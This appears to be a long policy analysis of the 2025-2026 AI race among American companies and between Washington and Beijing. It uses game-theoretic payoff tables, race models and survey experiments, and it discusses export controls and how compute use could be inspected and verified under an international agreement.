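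Anthropic faced the same suspicion from other critics. On November 18, 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The complaint was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its decision in February to drop the commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

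The complaint is a good one about Anthropic's safety, but it is weaker evidence of motive, because a company that feared its rivals would also warn about the danger and go on building. Anthropic told investors before the sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, and its shareholders now have a claim on how it does so.

### Sincere, profitable, or the cause

People who argue about these companies often conflate the claims that their fear of rivals is sincere, that it is profitable and that it is the reason they race. Evidence for any one of these claims does little to support or undermine the other two.

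The emails make it hard to believe that OpenAI's founders invented their fear of Google, since Altman had nothing to sell when he wrote to Musk. Like the scientists at Los Alamos, the founders may have told the truth about why they started. But eleven years later the company has investors, thousands of employees and contracts to honor, and fear may no longer be what keeps it racing.

A fear may be justified even if a company profits from it. If China were about to gain a decisive advantage, a company that sold the Pentagon a defense against it would still make money.

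Profit can also determine which sincere people end up in charge. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and who expect large personal rewards from continuing. Companies probably select for a particular response to fear in the same way. Someone who fears dangerous AI can raise billions of dollars if they conclude that a careful company must build it first, but not if they conclude that nobody should build it. People who reach the second conclusion may resign, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. Even if everyone who remained were honest, the industry would still be systematically biased toward the belief that a careful company must build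 it first, because that belief attracts money.

To tell whether fear of rivals or commercial interest drives a company, one would have to know what it would do if its rivals stopped and could prove it. The answer probably differs between companies. Nvidia would still want to sell chips. Meta has objected even to a short delay that applied to every American company, which suggests it would carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would slow down, and have given up something, though not much, to make that believable.

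### When the market itself is frightening

Greed and fear are hard to separate in business partly because one company's gain is often another's loss. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and each gets 50 if both hold back. Racing costs 30. A company that races alone takes 40 in sales from its rival and ends up with 60, leaving the rival with 10. If both race, each keeps half the market and gets 20. Greed, the gain from racing when the rival holds back, is 60 − 50 = 10. Fear, the loss avoided by racing when the rival races, is 20 − 10 = 10. The two are equal because the customers one company hopes to win are the ones the other is afraid of losing.

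Fear becomes larger than greed when a company that falls behind also loses its researchers and investors. Suppose a company that races alone takes only 20 from its rival, but the rival loses another 40 because its researchers and investors leave.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 20 |
| Hold back | 50 | −10 |

Neither company wants to race alone, because it would earn 40 instead of 50. But each would rather race than be left behind, and fear is now 30. The suspicion threshold is 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent. Two companies that care only about money could therefore race out of fear, and both would be worse off.

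This probably describes Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google or Meta, which have large profits from advertising and would survive a bad year in AI. It also suggests an easier remedy than a treaty. If a government or a group of investors guaranteed enough funding to cut the extra loss from 40 to 10, a company left behind would get 20, the same as if it had raced, so it could hold back regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

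The guarantee works only while racing alone is unprofitable. In the earlier example, where the winner takes 40 from its rival, a company would race even with no fear of collapse. The more its investors believe that the first company to build superintelligence will own most of the economy, the closer it is to that case, and the less effect reassurance has.

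## Washington and Beijing: what each government does and says

A government has no shares to sell, so a president who warns about a rival doesn't have Nvidia's reason to exaggerate, though he may have others, such as an election. Decisions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of what it believes than speeches are, and in AI most of those decisions have been about chips.

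### Washington's reasons

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The recommendation was not conditional on what China was doing, so a government could have adopted it out of either fear or ambition. The comparison also offers little reassurance, because the Manhattan Project continued after its own investigators had found that Germany had no bomb.

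When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, it said China was using such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. Keeping chips from an army is a limited aim. Seeking the largest possible lead has no such limit, and from Beijing it is hard to distinguish from seeking dominance.

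Under President Trump, the official reasons for chip export policy became more commercial. In May 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the government got 25 percent of the revenue. His advisers argued that Chinese companies that depended on American chips would be slower to develop their own. Even so, a president who believed that coming second would be the end of his country would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips for a share of the revenue.

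The administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, combines the motives in a single sentence, which begins with competitors racing to exploit AI and ends by demanding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*). The plan mentions China twice, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who wish it had said more. This suggests that fear of China was not the main concern behind the plan.

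Amodei's call for a slowdown came less than two months before the midterm elections. A group of Democrats asked the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the coming recess and pass AI safeguards. Johnson replied on September 13 that if Congress rushed, America "will lose the race to China". The next day Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about them, according to CBS News. Senator Ted Cruz had said the week before that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

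Trump and Cruz reach the same policy from different beliefs. Trump dismisses the danger from AI itself. Leaving loss of control out of the earlier stag hunt, as his view implies, cut the suspicion threshold from about 44 percent to about 5 percent. Cruz accepts that robots might kill people but assumes that American restraint would not prevent it. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told CBS News that American officials do think AI is risky, but that when they think about China their "number one concern" is technological competition.

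Domestic politics explains some of this. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, argues that politicians use China to sell an unpopular program, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers near their homes. Treasury Secretary Bessent seemed to be answering the same voters when he warned of a Chinese victory. But domestic politics doesn't explain the 2022 controls well. Washington imposed them before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few voters thought about AI, and they cost American chip companies sales. Security fears explain those controls best, though Sullivan's reason for them already went beyond security.

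### Is Beijing running the same race?

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to raise adoption of AI agents and devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

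Chinese companies have less money to spend on AI than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026 alone.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, while Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. China's plans and budgets can't settle this, because the American chip controls could have produced much the same pattern. A country that can't get enough chips for the largest models will put its effort into smaller ones and into using them, whatever its leaders prefer. For the same reason, China's not racing now is weak evidence of what it would do if Washington lifted the controls.

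Two of China's choices are better evidence of its intentions because export controls did not force them. A government determined to reach superintelligence with scarce chips would probably pool them in one laboratory, but as far as outsiders can tell, China's are spread across many competing companies. Beijing has also in effect blocked imports of the H200 to protect a domestic chip industry that may need a decade to catch up. If its leaders expected the next two or three years to decide the AI race, they would have bought every good chip on offer.

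For part of 2026, Washington was willing to sell these chips, but Beijing was unwilling to let its companies buy them. Neither government acted as if it believed in a sprint with a final winner. Beijing's refusal seems to reflect a fear of being cut off by a foreign supplier rather than a fear of losing a race to superintelligence.

Xi has spoken about the danger from AI itself more directly than Trump has. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of the technology, and in July he said that countries must work together to keep AI "always under human control". China's standards administration and internet regulator have also said that AI needs monitoring because it may escape human control. Yet Beijing, like Washington, has rejected calls to slow down. Wang says Beijing regards the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Xi may well mean what he says about AI and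 still expect an American slowdown plan to be a trap.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. One stated aim was to prevent misuse, and Washington gave a similar reason in 2022. Governments restrict exports of technology they think is worth protecting, so the draft suggests that Beijing is more confident in its AI than one would expect given China's chip shortage.

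### A quarrel over chips

The dispute over chips looks like a spiral, and each side starts the story at a different point. An American might begin in 2015, when Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for replacing foreign technology, including chips. A Chinese official might begin in April 2018, when Washington banned ZTE, a large Chinese telecoms company, from buying American parts. The ban, which Washington lifted that July, punished ZTE for lying to American officials after illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It brought the company close to collapse within weeks. Six weeks after the ban began, Xi complained that others controlled the core technologies China needs.

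The 2022 controls confirmed the lesson China had already drawn. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of protecting its hegemony in science and technology, and Beijing put more money and pressure behind domestic chips. Americans who already thought China wanted independence in order to challenge them could see this as proof. In 2026, Chinese companies were renting foreign computing power and using smuggled chips to get around the controls, and in November Washington responded by restricting the rentals.

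Amodei's September essay proposed restraint, but it also urged Washington to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ..." (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Two days after the essay appeared, the White House was rejecting its main idea.

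Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, fairly summarized the essay when he told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation but asks for restrictions to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, said the plan aimed to blunt China's advance, win friendly policies at home and keep investors excited. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily* also supported talks between the two governments on AI safety and complained that a global framework without China "is not quite global".

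American critics of the same essay, including David Sacks, had also called it a maneuver for commercial or political advantage, so the Chinese reaction is more than a fearful misreading of a friendly gesture.

Even a China that wanted only security would have had reason to refuse the agreement. In the earlier stag hunt, a country lost 2 by racing alone and nothing if both sides held back. Suppose the agreement also keeps China behind, and its leaders count this as a loss of 20. They then lose 20 by holding back, even if the Americans keep every promise, and still lose only 2 by racing alone, so China would race however much it trusted Washington. Game theorists would call this preference greedy, but China would have it only because the agreement would leave it exposed.

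Nobody had offered China an equal slowdown that both sides could check, so its answer in September is little evidence of whether it would accept one. Amodei would say that an equal slowdown gives up the lead that makes slowing down safe, and that view is consistent with his fear of authoritarian governments. Under his plan, China would have to accept being behind, which he thinks is too dangerous for America.

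### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in 2026, in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. After the May meeting, China's government said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump acknowledged that they had talked about "guardrails". CBS News reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, saw little sign of progress on the main disputes and noted that the White House had not confirmed any new dialogue. In September, *China Daily* still called the dialogue "planned".

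According to Common Dreams, the Washington meeting, set for September 24, was mostly about trade and resources and achieved little on AI. The site takes this as a sign that leaders don't really believe in the Chinese threat, since they would surely have discussed it if they did. But leaders who believed in it completely might also see no point in talking. A more ordinary explanation is that Trump thinks he is winning. He wrote in September that America was leading China "and all others", and a leader who feels comfortably ahead has little reason to bargain.

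Several experts on China think the two governments could take useful steps without a grand agreement. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggested that they share cybersecurity practices, work together to keep AI from terrorists and let lower-level officials exchange technical information. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favors "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. This approach doesn't require trust, so it could work even if the pessimists about China are right, but it can only cover precautions that don't slow a country down much.

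### The case that China is hostile

Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea that mutual fear drives the rivalry. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In July 2026 they argued that the United States and China want different world orders, and that AI is a way to gain the power to shape one. They follow the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms races are about politics, so removing the weapons or the misunderstandings would not end the conflict. They think America was slow to see this because it expected trade to make China more liberal.

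Skeptics of AI arms control with China say Beijing favors it for two reasons. The first is that Beijing intends to cheat, because American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. The second is that China trails in the best models and chips, so it would gain if the leader slowed down. They see the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier proposed in July 2025, as a way for Beijing to write the rules. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. About four of the break-ins succeeded.

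They also think nobody could check compliance with an AI treaty, because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to helping design proteins with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They note that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They point to Germany, which broke the Versailles Treaty while the other signatories looked on, and to the Soviet Union's record of cheating as precedents. They therefore argue that America and its allies should deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, should not expect cooperation, and should build as fast as they can.

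If Dodge and Hochberg are right about China, Glaser's advice for dealing with greedy states applies, and more reassurance would be a mistake. Much therefore depends on whether the evidence can distinguish a hostile rival from a frightened one, and most of what they cite can't do so by itself.

| What China has done | If it is mainly frightened | If it is mainly hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Spied on foreign companies and governments | It wants to see what a secretive rival has | It is stealing technology and preparing attacks |
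| Proposed a world AI organization | It wants a say in rules that others would write without it | It wants to slow the leader and write the rules itself |
| Rejected a slowdown in September | The terms would have kept it behind | It never meant to accept limits |
| Kept out American chips | It fears that Washington will cut it off | It wants to be independent before a confrontation |

Dodge and Hochberg's history is also selective. The Soviet germ weapons program, which expanded in secret after Moscow signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, would support their case better than any example they give. But under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles under mutual inspection. Moscow mostly complied with that treaty, which inspectors could verify, after cheating on the earlier one, which nobody could check. This record fits a hostile state and a frightened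 one equally well, so their claim about checking matters more than their claim about character.

Taiwan is much stronger evidence of greed. Dodge and Hochberg say China is planning to invade it, and whatever one thinks of Beijing's legal claim, a state that wanted only to be left alone would not need to take an island that governs itself. The inference from Taiwan to AI is less secure, because a government can be greedy about one territory it considers its own and defensive about everything else. *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College (Abbe 2026), reports that the political scientist David Kang and his co-authors argued in 2025 that China does not seek global dominance and that Washington's picture of it is "dangerously wrong".

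Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even if China's ambitions were limited to Taiwan, achieving them could give it a commanding position in AI, so Americans could not safely dismiss them as a local matter.

The argument that Beijing wants arms control because it is behind has another weakness. When Amodei, a prominent American, proposed slowing the leading companies, Beijing objected. Dodge and Hochberg can reply that China accepts only limits that favor it, and that Amodei's did not. But the same could be said of almost any government, including their own, and they themselves propose controls that would give Washington what they call an "asymmetric advantage". If Beijing cheated on a pact that kept it permanently behind, they would be right about the cheating, but the stag hunt example above shows that Beijing could cheat without any wish to dominate.

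### Whose fear people can see

Researchers can study people to test Butterfield's idea that each side feels its own fear but not the other's. In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and had visited the Soviet Union, reported that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them". Abbe sees the same mirror image today. Each government describes the other as expansionist and out to change the world order.

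Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in parallel surveys of the American and Chinese publics, experiments they ran in 2016 and published in 2024. According to Abbe, they used two imaginary conflicts, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. In both countries, people attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

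This is close to what the security dilemma predicts, but it doesn't show which public was wrong. Americans said America was acting defensively and the Chinese said it was not, so at least one public was mistaken about America, and the same goes for China. The mistake could be the one Butterfield described, failing to see that the other side is afraid, or it could be failing to see that one's own side is aggressive.

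The experimenters also asked some participants to first consider how the other side saw things. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese participants more willing to escalate, because they took the step as a sign of weakness. Abbe thinks Americans might now react as the Chinese did, because their opinion of China has worsened since 2016. In 2024, a record 42 percent of Americans called China an enemy. The share who viewed it favorably rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 27 percent by 2026, but 71 percent still did not.

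Other researchers have found the same asymmetry but disagree about how to reduce it. In a 2012 experiment that Abbe describes, American adults wanted less military activity in the South China Sea but assumed that Chinese citizens wanted their own country to escalate. Those who saw the Chinese as similar to themselves tended to assume that they wanted calm too. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people of four things that should calm them, including nuclear weapons, trade and the fact that the fear is mutual, but none of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyzed survey data from the two countries, found that seeing the other side's view lowered support for escalation, and that nationalism was the more reliable cause of hawkish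 opinions.

Surveys about a dispute over islands may not show how presidents would act in a dispute over AI. The difference between survey respondents and leaders may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one from political elites and one from the general public, and concluded that scholars had exaggerated the gap. Governments also can't rely on committees to correct a leader's bias. In experiments by Kertzer and several colleagues, groups were just as prone as individuals to the biases that favor hawkish choices. In another set of experiments, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information.

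*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's theory of trust in the laboratory. Signals of good intent changed behavior in the direction the theory predicts, but players cooperated significantly less often than predicted, and whether reassurance worked depended heavily on how much trust there was to begin with. A costly signal of restraint, such as a delayed AI model or a cancelled export ban, may therefore achieve less than the theory suggests, especially between Washington and Beijing, which would start with very little trust.

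### Playing it out

Strategy games put people closer to the position of officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series that RAND has run called "Day After AGI". Participants face an invented crisis in a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council, with someone playing the national security adviser, and work out what it means for the country. One of the scenarios is called "Two Moonshots". Such an exercise can show how quickly a room of Americans would choose to speed up, but not what Beijing would do, because the scenario's writers decide that in advance.

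Simpler games with a live opponent can show something about how rivals affect each other. In one that Abbe reports, Canadians played several rounds of an arms race against an "enemy". Players did better together and ended more peacefully when both tried to understand how the other saw the situation, but ended less peacefully when both felt sympathy for the other. In another game, imagining a partner's view led students in China's Zhejiang province to send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive.

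Quek's laboratory games are most relevant to a race in which power shifts fast. In a 2015 experiment, summarized on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, he separated two possible causes of conflict, players' private information and their inability to bind themselves to keep a promise once the balance of power had changed. This inability to commit made conflict much more common. When power shifted, whether players could hide information from each other made no significant difference.

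## Whether seeing more would slow the race

Formal models give different answers on whether opening the laboratories would slow racers who hurry because they can't see each other, mainly because the models let players see different things. Learning how far a rival has got can make a race more dangerous, but news that the rival has stopped usually makes everyone safer if it arrives in time.

### When knowing makes it worse

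The best-known argument that openness can backfire comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model works like this:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
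4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

A team can never gain more than 1 point by dropping its precautions, so when μ is large, skill matters more than recklessness. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

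| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Strong enmity (e = 1), μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Milder enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the other team can win by choosing one just below 0.6. It will do so because it prefers a nearly 60 percent chance of its own success to a rival's success, which is worth nothing to it. To be secure, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the other team could not win even with no precautions. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader takes more risk in a close race.

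A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which is rarer than two teams being close. The exception is the last row of the table, where enmity is mild, skill matters little, and full openness is safer than private knowledge.

In this model no team can ever hold back, so teams can learn how close the race is but not that it is unnecessary. This fits the American companies better than it fits Washington and Beijing. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their loss figures, they showed each other more precisely how close they were.

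Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version the higher score does not always win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, full openness is the more dangerous condition only when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. Below it, cutting corners gains a state less, and the main effect of openness is to show states that are far apart that they need not compete so hard.

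They think *m* rises as people understand a technology better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they spent accordingly. If AI developers are as sure as they sound that more computing power and better algorithms will produce stronger models, *m* is probably high now.

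Emery-Xu and colleagues also fit four historical cases to their model. After Sputnik revealed a small gap publicly, the United States sped up. South Africa built its bombs in secret and set off no race. Khrushchev tried to discourage the Americans by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Americans built more instead. Most countries that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons don't try to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because there is only one for each combination of secrecy and size of gap.

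Similarly, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds conditions in which racing is the only stable outcome for two nearly equal states, even if both admit that a race will probably end in ruin. By most estimates Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so measuring the gap more exactly might not calm anybody.

### When a rival can be seen to stop

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and models what happens when companies can see each other stop.

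In one model, two companies each earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rival's does. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends everyone's profits, and stopping is permanent. If each company sees at once when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both stop by the point where the danger outweighs what a company could gain by carrying on alone. A company that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue.

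If each company is slow to notice when the other stops, both may race until disaster, because the one that stopped first would fall behind for too long.

Doubt about the rival makes this worse. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop, and that racing would bring a disaster after about a year on average. With the payoffs in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the result depends on how long it takes to notice that a rival has stopped:

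- If it takes more than about 28 months, both may stop at an agreed moment, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. They may also both race.
- If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, they always race. Waiting for proof has become cheap enough that each prefers to wait, so neither stops and there is never any proof.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough.

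The payoffs are invented, and a real company could restart after stopping, which changes the analysis in ways that Fudenberg and Koh are still studying. Still, a small increase in transparency could plausibly do harm even where a large one would help, so a government that funds inspection should probably make it quick.

News that a rival is behind also has to come early to slow a race. Albert Einstein, whose letter had helped start the American bomb project, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". By the time the Americans learned of the German failure, their own project was too far along for the news to stop it.

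### How good the inspectors would have to be

In the original stag hunt, a government should race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 4.8 percent. Suppose it begins by thinking there is a 20 percent chance of a secret program, and that inspectors then look and find nothing. If they would catch 80 percent of secret programs, the remaining suspicion is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8 percent

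so the government can hold back only if its inspectors are better than that. If it thinks defeat would be ten times worse, they have to catch more than 98 percent. If it counts loss of control as well, with the costs used earlier, its threshold is 44 percent and it could hold back with no inspectors at all.

Engineers can improve the inspectors, but in these examples beliefs about defeat and accidents matter more than any likely improvement in cameras or satellites.

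### What inspectors could check

New chips are the easiest to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips. An inspectorate could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center.

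Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because these sites need unusually large cooling equipment. One automatic classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they say intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers.

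That range is uncomfortable because, by the rough rate used earlier, an owner who had the methods could train a model near the frontier with about 20,000 chips.

Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras in a declared data center, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check it against the developer's report. As a last resort, they could cut the power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would use such checks, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would be the hardest part to check because researchers can come up with ideas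 without a data center.

No rival governments use any such system yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as possible now, but they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits from Miles Brundage and others, who call the top level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Hostile governments would want that level, which includes short-notice inspections and monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception.

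Inspection has moved fastest on safety practice inside American companies. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees, and Amodei wants a law to require them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, advocated similar steps. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before the standards are settled.

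These auditors may help American companies trust each other. They do little to help countries see what their rivals are doing, since Beijing has no reason to believe an auditor hired by an American company, and no Chinese company has signed. The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it would carry only what each side decides to report.

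### What an inspector takes home

To prove that it has no secret program, a government has to show inspectors where its chips are, how power reaches them and what runs on them. A rival could use the chips' locations and power supply to plan an attack, and inspecting what runs on them might reveal code, customers' data or the model itself. Gan (2026) reports in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to confirm compliance can itself threaten security.

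A deal requires a level of inspection thorough enough to catch cheating but limited enough to be safe. This was possible for missile silos because satellites could count them without showing how the missiles worked. For AI, fewer levels of inspection meet both conditions. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Even a friendly inspection can expose such information, which is why Anthropic blacked out parts of METR's report.

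Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and they say verification has worked under these conditions before. Their argument fits one enormous government project, but it fits less well if developers can train a frontier model on a modest number of chips in the same data centers that serve their customers.

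Better tools could let rivals check more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic between a data center and the outside world instead of examining each machine, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Other researchers have designed proofs that would let a developer show what it trained without handing over the model. These methods would protect secrets but would not hide the data center itself.

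### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated, is the clearest example of a ban that nobody could check. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, and three years later both countries signed the convention, which provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

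Moscow then expanded its program. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug maker, and some in closed cities that most maps left out. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible. He and his colleagues could examine the site only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they showed that the victims had lived and worked downwind of the laboratory.

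Secrecy seems to have misled both sides. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that they had no program. He soon resigned and moved to the United States. If many of his colleagues shared his belief, an inspection twenty years earlier might have weakened the case for the Soviet program. But he is only one witness, and he was writing for American readers. A military that wanted the weapons anyway could also have found the belief convenient.

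Inspection would not have been enough by itself. The West learned the most from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat's laboratories in January 1991, their hosts obstructed them, and Russia never opened its military sites. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but an agreement on mutual visits made that year soon broke down.

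Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would not catch cheaters and would endanger defense and commercial secrets. Biological laboratories are small, have peaceful uses and hold secrets that companies want to protect. AI development also has peaceful uses and involves such secrets, and it can increasingly be done on a small scale.

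### Time to respond

Even perfect inspectors can only give a warning. Gan models how long a warning remains useful while two countries pause. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that breaks the agreement can move.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring a secret program takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Gan says his numbers are illustrative, but a plan he uses as a test case, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a five-year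 pause.

By the same reasoning, an agreement that also limited new chips would last longer, and new chips are what inspectors can track best.

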